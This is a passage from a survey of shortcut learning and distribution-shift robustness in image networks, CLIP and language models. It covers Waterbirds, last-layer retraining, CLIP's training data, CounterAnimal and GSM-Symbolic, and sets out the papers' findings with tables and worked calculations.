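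Such clean results depend on specially built data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain that researchers had used semi-synthetic pictures because they lacked a general, rigorous definition of a feature. They then supply one for networks with a single hidden layer and establish the bias there. The stacked pictures were also an extreme case because relying on the digit gave the right answer in every training example, as relying on position did in the star-and-moon example.

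Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an account of when networks move on to complex features. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data:

total cost = cost of describing the rule + cost of describing the labels, given the rule

A background rule is short to describe, but its exceptions must be described too. If 5% of the birds are mismatched, there are five exceptions in 100 pictures and 5,000 in 100,000. With enough data, a longer rule that recognises birds gives a shorter total description. Networks followed the predicted order on a semi-synthetic benchmark. The account also predicts that more data can do harm, by making it worthwhile to learn complex cues that are unreliable elsewhere. If a dataset contains no exceptions, more of the same data adds no reason to abandon the simple rule. This fits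 Geirhos and colleagues' warning that larger datasets do not remove opportunities for shortcuts.

### Availability against reliability

A feature can also be easy to use because it takes up most of the picture. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate a feature's predictivity, or how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data with two features and set the predictivity and availability of each independently. The intended feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal in the input was 64 times as strong.

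Networks relied on the shortcut more than the statistically best classifier would, and deeper networks relied on it even more. Linear models were relatively unbiased. In a version with images, ResNet-18 favoured the colour of a large circle over that of a smaller square, even when the square's colour was more predictive.

Hermann and colleagues also derived an approximate formula for very wide networks with one hidden layer. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product

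a × μ

where a is the feature's availability and μ is a measure of its predictivity, defined so that Φ(μ) is the share of cases in which the feature is right (Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution). A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.282, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.036. The less reliable feature therefore has more influence once it is 1.282 / 1.036 = 1.24 times as available. The formula gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

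Backgrounds fit this description well because they usually cover more of a picture than the object does. On a version of the Waterbirds dataset, Hermann and colleagues found that ResNet-18 relied on the background more than was justified by how well it predicted the label. The network was better at recognising birds on mismatched backgrounds when the researchers reduced the background's area or removed its colour.

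### Fifty networks with the same score

These biases make some rules more likely than others, but they do not fully determine which one a network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many rules that do equally well on the standard test. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. They tested all 50 networks on ObjectNet and on heavily distorted copies of ImageNet's test pictures.

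| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The networks' performance varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and their ImageNet scores were little help in predicting which networks would do best on the pixelated ones.

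The seed explains the differences between the networks but not the drop they share. Pixelation lowered their scores by 56 points on average, far more than scores varied between seeds. On ObjectNet their scores were nearly identical, so the seed explains almost none of the drop there. The seed did affect which objects they recognised, since two of the networks gave different answers on 51% of ObjectNet's pictures, compared with 25% of ImageNet's pictures of the same classes.

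D'Amour and colleagues found that the seed had a larger effect on a specific shortcut in language. They trained 100 versions of BERT to judge how similar two sentences are, and all did about equally well on the standard test. They then measured whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions.

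Underspecification explains some shortcuts, but others score better than the intended rule. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around suspicious moles, so a network that uses the marks may score higher on the standard test than one that examines only the skin. Training with a different seed will not help, because the best-scoring rule uses the marks. In an underspecified case, a rule based on the intended feature scores as well as the shortcut, so engineers could in principle select it without losing accuracy.

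### What a network has learned but does not use

These explanations all concern the features a network uses to answer, but networks also learn features they hardly use, as ImageNet networks did with shape. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds in which different shares of the birds matched their backgrounds. They tested each network on birds against ordinary backgrounds and against plain grey.

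| Training pictures | Worst group, ordinary backgrounds | Worst group, plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% match | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% match | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% match | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| All on plain grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was given no images of birds on mismatched backgrounds in this training, and such backgrounds often caused it to misclassify birds. When the background was removed, it recognised birds almost as well as the network trained only on images of birds without backgrounds.

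To use this ability, Kirichenko and colleagues kept all the layers that extract features from a picture and replaced only the last one, which weights the features and adds them up. They trained the new last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. Waterbirds has four groups, and the smallest has 133 pictures in the validation data, so a balanced set contains only 4 × 133 = 532 pictures. The table shows the results for four datasets, with averages weighted by each group's share of the original training data.

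| Dataset and suspected shortcut | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA (is the hair blond?): gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI: negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments (is the comment toxic?): groups mentioned | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

This is strong evidence against the sceptical reading that a network which fails on birds shown on mismatched backgrounds has learned only backgrounds. The Waterbirds network could tell the birds apart but gave that information too little weight. Ordinary training had not corrected the weights because using the background improves accuracy on data like the training set, as the falling averages show.

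The network had first trained on ImageNet, which probably accounted for some of its ability to recognise birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also tested networks without this pretraining on stacked pictures like Shah and colleagues'. When the digit matched the lower half in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, a new last layer could classify the lower half nearly as accurately as a network trained on that half alone. When the digit always matched, this still worked if the lower half showed clothing or another digit, but not if it showed a vehicle. Shah and colleagues' result therefore holds for the pictures they used, but not if the digit fails to match in even 1% of the training pictures.

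Retraining the last layer also works less well against some shortcuts than others. It raised an ImageNet network's shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, much less than training the whole network on stylized pictures did.

Recent work supports the main finding. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) compares ways of training a last layer on the same features from each of four networks. Ordinary training gave worst-group accuracies between 20% and 84%, while methods meant to protect the worst group averaged between 63% and 95%. These figures exclude 33 of the 200 runs because of low accuracy. *A²* (2026) reports 94.0% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds after retraining the last layer of ViT-B, a newer type of image network.

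The balanced data are essential. Earlier researchers had reported gains from retraining the last layer on held-out data as unbalanced as the training set, and called this a "free lunch". Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found no improvement when the two sets had the same balance. The methods that seemed to work without balanced groups had been balancing them indirectly, for example by giving more weight to pictures the original network did poorly on. A network may have learned the intended feature, but it still needs a signal from outside the ordinary training data to rely on that feature more.

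Retraining the last layer does not remove the shortcut completely either. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested the method on a skin cancer detector. Nearly half of the harmless moles in its training pictures had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the cancers did. Retraining raised accuracy on cancers without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on harmless moles without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%. Some features the new layer kept responded to the mole when it appeared alone, but to the patch when there was one.

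A last layer cannot separate two cues that earlier layers have merged into one feature. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) traces this mixing to a step in many convolutional networks that averages each feature over the whole image. On photographs of objects combined with digits, last-layer retraining increased the network's measured reliance on the object only from 69.9% to 81.6%. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that last-layer retraining also does not fully capture a network's ability to use the intended features, so it can understate what the network has learned.

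## Robustness of CLIP and other models pretrained on web data

Retraining the last layer on balanced data helps only with a shortcut that someone has already identified. Another approach is to train the whole network on pictures from a much wider range of sources, hoping that a cue that works in one source will fail in others. The best-known model trained this way is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It did far better than earlier networks on ObjectNet and several other shifted tests, and researchers have since tried to work out why.

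### Accuracy beyond what the standard test predicts

A network's score on a shifted test is not enough to show how robust it is. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model whose score falls from 80% to 75% and another whose score falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores higher on the shifted test, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5.

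As Recht and colleagues had found with ImageNetV2, networks that do better on the standard test usually do better on the shifted one too. Taori and colleagues therefore measure how far a model f rises above that trend, and call the result its effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary ImageNet network that scores x on the standard test. To find β, they converted each accuracy p to logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)) and fitted a straight line to the results of 78 ordinary networks. The conversion stretches both ends of the scale, where points are harder to gain. A rise from 90% to 93.1% counts as much as one from 50% to 60%, because both multiply the odds of a correct answer by 1.5.

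We can get a rough version of the line for ImageNetV2 from just two of Recht and colleagues' networks, AlexNet (56.5% on the old test, 44.0% on the new) and PNASNet (82.9% and 72.2%):

logit(acc₂) = 0.91 × logit(acc₁) − 0.48

The predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy for a network that scores 76.2% on ImageNet is 64.1%. ResNet-101 scores 76.2% on ImageNet and 64.3% on ImageNetV2, so its effective robustness, the actual accuracy minus the predicted accuracy, is about zero.

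Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used some method intended to make them more robust, such as special data augmentation. They focused mainly on natural distribution shifts, where the test images are unaltered photographs. Most of the methods gave no effective robustness to these shifts, even when they helped with artificial distortions such as blur.

The main exceptions were models trained on much more data, but they were only slightly above the line. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above it, and networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures were 1.5 points above. More data did not always help, since a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million of Google's pictures was 0.2 points below the line.

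A model can also have high effective robustness and still be less accurate than an ordinary model on shifted data. On a test that compares neighbouring frames of a video, networks trained to resist tiny malicious changes to pixels were 6.7 points above the line on average. But the ResNet-50s among them were 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than an ordinary ResNet-50. They were above the line only because they had lost so much standard accuracy that it predicted an even lower score.

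### Classifying pictures with captions

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million pictures from the internet and their accompanying text. According to *CLIP*, OpenAI's introduction to the model, the training task was to pick which of 32,768 randomly chosen text snippets belonged to a given picture. The networks learned to produce similar lists for a picture and its caption.

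To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a sentence for each possible class c:

answer = the class c for which image list · text list("a photo of a c") is largest

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples from the benchmark. CLIP matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training pictures.

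OpenAI's researchers compared their best CLIP model with ResNet-101, which has the same accuracy on ImageNet:

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 (rebuilt test set) | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet (unusual angles and rooms) | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (black and white sketches) | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 37.7% | 88.9% |
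| ImageNet-A (photographs that fooled a ResNet-50) | 2.7% | 77.1% |

On ImageNetV2, CLIP's accuracy is about six points above the trend line for standard ImageNet models, several times the largest gain that Taori and colleagues found from extra data. Across seven natural distribution shifts, CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between standard and shifted accuracy.

The scores in different rows are not directly comparable, because some tests use fewer classes. ImageNet-R, for example, covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000. The last row also exaggerates CLIP's advantage, because ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so a similar model such as ResNet-101 was bound to do badly.

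OpenAI suggested that earlier models had "cheated" by optimising for the benchmark. To test this, its researchers fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training images. Accuracy rose by 9.2 percentage points on ImageNet and 5.8 on ImageNetV2, but fell by 3.8 on ObjectNet, 2.8 on ImageNet Sketch and 4.7 on ImageNet-R.

So raising ImageNet accuracy by nearly ten points brought no general improvement. The classifier did gain accuracy on ImageNetV2, which Recht and colleagues built by copying ImageNet's collection procedure. This suggests that it had learned regularities of that procedure. Some of these may be harmless labelling conventions, such as whether to label a picture "desktop computer" or "monitor". OpenAI's researchers said they did not know whether the gain came from exploiting spurious correlations.

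CLIP could still use shortcuts even though it never trained on the benchmark. If cows usually stand on grass in both web photographs and the test images, detecting grass will help a model recognise cows in both. CLIP also did badly on some very simple pictures. It read only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, an old and easy benchmark, while people read 99.75%. OpenAI gives this as an example of CLIP generalising poorly to images that its training data did not cover.

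### The source of the pictures

CLIP differed from ImageNet networks in several ways at once, so the scores do not show which difference made it more robust. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examined five possible causes separately.

| Possible cause | Comparison | Effect on effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
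| Captions during training | captions or class labels for the same pictures | none |
| Number of pictures | random subsets of the same data | none |
| Contrastive training (matching related pairs) | several such methods, all using ImageNet pictures | little or none |
| Wording of the class descriptions | more than 100 variations | none beyond the effect of lower accuracy |
| Source of the pictures | ImageNet or YFCC, a broader Flickr collection | higher with YFCC |

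To compare captions with labels, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They then trained one model on the pictures with this text and another on the same pictures with their class labels. Both models followed roughly the same line, well below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with OpenAI's trained text network made the captioned model more accurate but no more robust.

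They also ran the experiment in reverse, removing the language from YFCC-15M, a dataset of nearly 15 million captioned photographs that was known to make CLIP more robust. They trained a network on the pictures alone, then taught it class names using the 1.7 million pictures whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name. Its effective robustness was similar to that of a CLIP model trained on the full captions. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for the CLIP model.

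The number of training images affects a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness. A few wordings of the descriptions did seem to increase effective robustness, but Fang and colleagues found that these made the model less accurate, and that mixing in random answers had the same effect. Random guessing is equally accurate on every test, so adding it shrinks the gap in accuracy between two tests without making the model better.

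Fang and colleagues concluded that the training pictures account for almost all of CLIP's robustness. Captions helped indirectly by letting OpenAI use varied pictures without paying people to label them. For OpenAI's own model, the evidence rests partly on ruling out other explanations, because its training data are private and the models in these experiments were much less accurate.

The experiments also don't show what about the pictures improves robustness. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr too, so the website cannot explain the improvement. ImageNet's makers searched for particular classes and had workers select pictures that showed them, which probably removed many of the unusual views and settings that people post online.

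### Training without drawings

Training on web data could help a network recognise a drawing of a dog in two ways. The network might learn what dogs look like from varied photographs, well enough to recognise one in a drawing. Or it might recognise the drawing because it trained on millions of drawings.

Copies of the test pictures in the training data explain little of CLIP's advantage. OpenAI searched CLIP's training data for duplicates of 35 test sets and found a median overlap of 2.2%, which rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 points. ObjectNet had no overlap because its photographs were newer than the training data. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) also removed training pictures that were very similar to the test pictures. This lowered CLIP's accuracy by a relative 11% on ImageNet-Sketch and 6% on ImageNet-R.

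Removing the training pictures most similar to the test pictures still left about 11 million drawings and other renditions in the training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tried to remove all of them. They labelled 19,000 pictures from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained a classifier to sort the rest. They kept only pictures classified with very high confidence, which left 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million pictures each and tested them on photographs and renditions, after removing any renditions from the photograph test sets and any photographs from the rendition test sets.

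| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on drawings when its training data contained none. The random sample used for comparison contained only about 8–14% renditions, plus many ambiguous pictures. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to a new style.

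That is too strong as a description of CLIP's robustness in general. On ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, which consist of photographs, the model trained only on photographs had the same effective robustness as models trained on the full range of web pictures, so its advantage there cannot come from drawings. It could still come from training on similar photographs, since the web has many pictures of chairs lying on their sides and plates in bedrooms. Testing this would require removing photographs with unusual angles and settings from the training data, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed drawings.

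The model's 17.8% accuracy on drawings was still far above chance, since there were hundreds of classes. Training on photographs also made drawings easier to learn. Models trained on more photographs needed far fewer drawings to reach the same accuracy on them.

These results change what the older tests measure. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that about 89% of ImageNet's training images are photographs, which makes ImageNet-Sketch a test of distribution shift for networks trained on ImageNet. For CLIP it is closer to a standard test, so a high score does not show that CLIP can handle new kinds of images.

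The results also count against the view that the failures of ImageNet networks show a permanent limit of deep learning. Fang and colleagues got more robust networks by changing the training images, without a new kind of network or a new theory of vision. However, this helps only in situations that the new data cover.

### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Web data have their own regularities. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argued that the usual tests overstate CLIP's robustness because their makers designed them around the weaknesses of networks trained on ImageNet. They instead built a test around CLIP's weaknesses, using photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife.

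Researchers built the CounterAnimal test by labelling the background of each photograph by hand and giving the photographs to one CLIP model. They kept an animal only if the model's accuracy on it varied by more than five points between backgrounds. For each animal, they put photographs with the model's best background in an easy group and those with its worst background in a hard group. The test has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 kinds of animal. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass.

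| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to choose the photographs) | LAION, 400 million | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp, filtered | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
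| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

The first row overstates the drop because Wang and colleagues sorted the photographs by this model's own successes and failures. Some of its 30-point drop is therefore due to chance, and the same is true of the polar bear result. The other models provide a fairer test, and they all did worse on the hard group too.

Wang and colleagues emphasise that ImageNet networks were more robust than CLIP on this test. The comparison is fairest between models with similar scores on the easy photographs. OpenAI's larger CLIP and the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 both scored about 85% on these, but CLIP scored 4.7 points lower on the hard ones. The difference between the DataComp model and ConvNeXt-L was only 1.6 points. The claim that these backgrounds have "limited influence" on ImageNet networks is hard to reconcile with ResNet-50's drop of 15 points.

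ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet had misclassified, and CLIP did far better than ResNets on them. For CounterAnimal, Wang and colleagues instead selected backgrounds on which a CLIP model did badly, and CLIP models did somewhat worse than networks trained on ImageNet. Because each test was built from the errors of one kind of model, neither can settle which kind is more robust overall.

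*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on backgrounds cannot be the only cause of these gaps. Another likely cause is that animals look different in different places. The CLIP model that Wang and colleagues used for sorting recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% of those in trees, but a vulture in the sky has its wings spread and one in a tree usually does not.

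Pasted pictures avoid this problem because the animal stays the same. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds. CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land. For landbirds, it scored 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. CLIP had not trained on Waterbirds, so it must have learned to associate birds with backgrounds from its web data. Its score on its worst group, waterbirds on land, was still about ten points higher than the worst-group score of Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50, which had trained on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) extends the idea to 33 classes, including chimpanzees and dishwashers, and puts every class in front of the same range of generated backgrounds.

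The changes that reduced CLIP's accuracy loss on CounterAnimal are consistent with the work on its training data. Larger CLIP models lost less accuracy, but more data alone made little difference. Increasing the training set from 400 million to 2 billion LAION images reduced one CLIP model's accuracy loss only from 20.9 to 20.0 points. Models trained on carefully filtered collections did better than models of the same size trained on LAION.

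Wang and colleagues also proved that training a simplified version of CLIP will align captions with backgrounds if the two are strongly correlated and the background takes up enough of the picture. They fine-tuned real CLIP models on pictures in which each of nine kinds of object had its own background colour 80% of the time. When the colours changed, models trained with CLIP's method were no more robust than models trained in the ordinary way with labels.

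CLIP may have bigger weaknesses than misleading backgrounds. *From What to How* (2025) analysed the internal components of CLIP models and found more than 220 cases where they responded to the wrong thing. Some involved misleading visual cues, and others involved ambiguous names, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, or writing in the picture. CLIP was more robust than linear classifiers to misleading visual cues, but significantly worse with ambiguous names and writing. Those errors come with the ability to use language, which ImageNet networks lack.

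### Seeing objects that are not there

Many models that answer questions about pictures use CLIP or a similar network to process the image, so they could inherit its associations. Wang and colleagues tested two early ones, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, by having them choose among 20 names for each animal. MiniGPT-4 scored 8 points lower on the hard photographs than on the easy ones, and LLaVA-1.5 scored 10 points lower.

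A background can also lead these models to report an object that is missing. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests for this by erasing an object from a photograph and asking the model whether the object is there. A model that still answers "yes" must be relying on something else, such as the rest of the scene.

They used such cases to retrain LLaVA-1.6-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, lowering the probability of answers that only the background supported. The models then reported fewer objects that were not in the image, and their general performance stayed about the same or improved in most of the tests. This suggests that background associations had caused some of the errors. Part of the improvement could come from the models answering "no" more often, so their scores on objects that are present also matter.

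These are small open models, far less capable than the leading models of late 2026. The blind tests of GPT-5.1 and Gemini discussed above show that larger models also describe things they cannot have seen. But those tests removed the whole picture, so they did not measure how much a misleading background would affect larger models.

### Traces of the camera

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied cues that, unlike a grassy background, people cannot normally see, such as the faint traces left by a camera model or by JPEG compression, the standard way to shrink photo files. Earlier work had shown that a simple classifier could recover this information from the features of pretrained image networks. Stojnić and colleagues wanted to know why the networks had learned it.

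They attribute this to a correlation between the subject of a photograph and the camera and settings used to take it. In a large LAION collection, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, and photographs of birds differ from those of kitchens in exposure time. A network learning to match pictures with captions can therefore use traces of the camera as weak evidence about the subject.

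To test this, they assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings and re-saved every training picture. Each picture got its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. They trained a ResNet-50 for each of several values of p.

As p rose, the JPEG setting became easier to read from the network's features. Accuracy rose on test pictures saved according to the same scheme but fell on the original test pictures, though noticeably only when the correlation was strong. Zech and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. The features also contained more information about resizing and camera make, which nobody had manipulated, so the network had apparently become more sensitive to fine pixel traces in general.

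The natural correlations are weaker than most of the artificial ones. Stojnić and colleagues measured them with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two properties are unrelated and 1 when one fully determines the other. Between JPEG settings and classes, it was only 0.047 in standard ImageNet and 0.067 in the larger version with about 21,000 classes. Networks trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to such traces.

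For camera settings, the researchers trained CLIP-style models on three sets of 6.4 million LAION pictures, with V at 0.396, 0.255 (the natural level) and 0.166. The models trained on the most correlated set were the most adversely affected by camera settings and the worst at recognising objects. Those trained on the least correlated set recognised objects best, though some of this improvement may have come from a more balanced range of topics, because the researchers weakened the correlation by evening out the topics.

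Varying the colours of training pictures, blurring them and turning some grey made a ResNet-50 much less sensitive to which camera took a picture and how the file was processed. Hermann and colleagues had used similar changes to make networks favour shape over texture. Stojnić and colleagues found that sensitivity to cameras and file processing partly explains why some image networks are good at telling AI-generated pictures from real photographs.

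## Altered versions of familiar tasks for language models

CLIP could classify drawings largely because it had trained on drawings. Similarly, language models train on so much text that they may solve a reasoning task from memory rather than by a method that works on new problems. Researchers test for this by altering a familiar task so that the method still works but the memorised answer is wrong.

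Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, write a task as f_w(x), where x is the question and w is the set of conditions people normally take for granted, such as counting in base 10. An ordinary test changes only x, while a counterfactual task variant changes w and states the new conditions in the prompt.

### Addition in base 9

One of their tasks was adding two-digit numbers in different bases. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. The procedure in base 9 is the same, except that we carry at nine instead of ten because the digits stop at 8. In the right column, 7 + 2 makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. In the left column, 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, so the answer is 100.

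The table shows how GPT-4 did when told to reason step by step. The last column is a comprehension check, in which the model only had to name the next number.

| Base | No examples | 16 worked examples | Naming the next number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 99.9% | 98% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 88.4% | 90% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 86.9% | 91% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 88.7% | 100% |

Without examples, GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer. That suggests its accuracy depended partly on how often each base appeared in its training data. But a single worked example raised its score in base 8 to 97.3%. One example is too little to learn the method from, so GPT-4 had probably learned most of it in training and was applying it unreliably. In the other bases the gap narrowed but did not close.

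GPT-4 also did worse on altered versions of other tasks:

| Task | Altered condition | Normal version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what a Python program returns | lists start at 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |
| Completing a trio in the card game SET | one rule changed | 100% | 61% |
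| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% |

The chess result comes closest to showing that a skill was missing, because GPT-4 scored near the 50% expected from guessing even though it could correctly state where the swapped pieces started. On most tasks the models stayed above chance, and models that did well on the normal version tended to do well on the altered one. Wu and colleagues therefore describe reasoning and reciting as two ends of a continuum.

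They also admit that the two versions may not be equally hard. For example, sums in base 9 have more digits on average. They suspect that people could adapt to the new conditions given enough time, but did not test this.

### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made smaller changes to 100 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. They turned each question into a template with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 new questions. They also made a version with two extra clauses that add steps to the problem, and another with a clause that sounds relevant but isn't.

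| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning may be closer to "sophisticated pattern matching" than to logic. The first two columns weakly support this. They wrote that every model did worse with new names and numbers, but GPT-4o lost only 0.1 points, and o1-mini and Llama-3-8B did slightly better.

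Some of the larger drops may be chance. The original questions are one set of 100, and a model's score varies from one such set to another. Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82.1% over the 50 new sets, with a standard deviation of 3.38 points. Its score on the originals was therefore

(88.0 − 82.1) / 3.38 = 1.7 standard deviations above average

which is not very unusual. For Gemma-2-9B the figure is 2.6, which is harder to dismiss. Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported significant drops for most models, but their test treated the score on the originals as exact. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that this score is also a sample. Mirzadeh and colleagues reject that assumption, but concede that their results would not be significant if they accepted it.

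They also point out that 21 of the 25 models did unusually well on the originals. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because every model answered the same 100 questions. If those questions happened to be a little easier than the new ones, nearly all the models would do better on them.

The originals probably were easier. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the new questions tend to contain larger numbers. They measured a question's numerical load by adding up the logarithms of its numbers:

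load = log₁₀(n₁) + log₁₀(n₂) + …

A question with the numbers 5 and 20 has a load of 2, and one with 50 and 200 has a load of 4. Długosz and colleagues then retested 20 of the models, all with downloadable weights, and allowed for some templates being harder than others. Only eight models showed a significant change, and the size of the numbers accounted for half of the remaining cases. Five of the eight showed no significant change with any of four other prompt formats, two of which had the model write a program instead of doing the arithmetic. With only 100 originals, the study could have missed small effects in the other 12 models.

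### Five small kiwis

The irrelevant clauses caused much larger drops in accuracy, too large to be due to chance. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama-3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

A model might do this because school problems usually mention a number only if the solver needs it. That is a shortcut, but it is also a reasonable guess about what the questioner wants. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tried to separate the two explanations. Apple had not released Mirzadeh and colleagues' questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones for the post. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was irrelevant and approved only 117.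 It rejected, for instance, a clause saying that some of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers".

On the full set, models did about as badly as in the original study. On the 117 approved questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which could be chance. The GPT-4o result is the most informative, because the version tested was current when the original study came out. Progress since 2024 cannot explain its recovery, so the wording of the clauses must have mattered.

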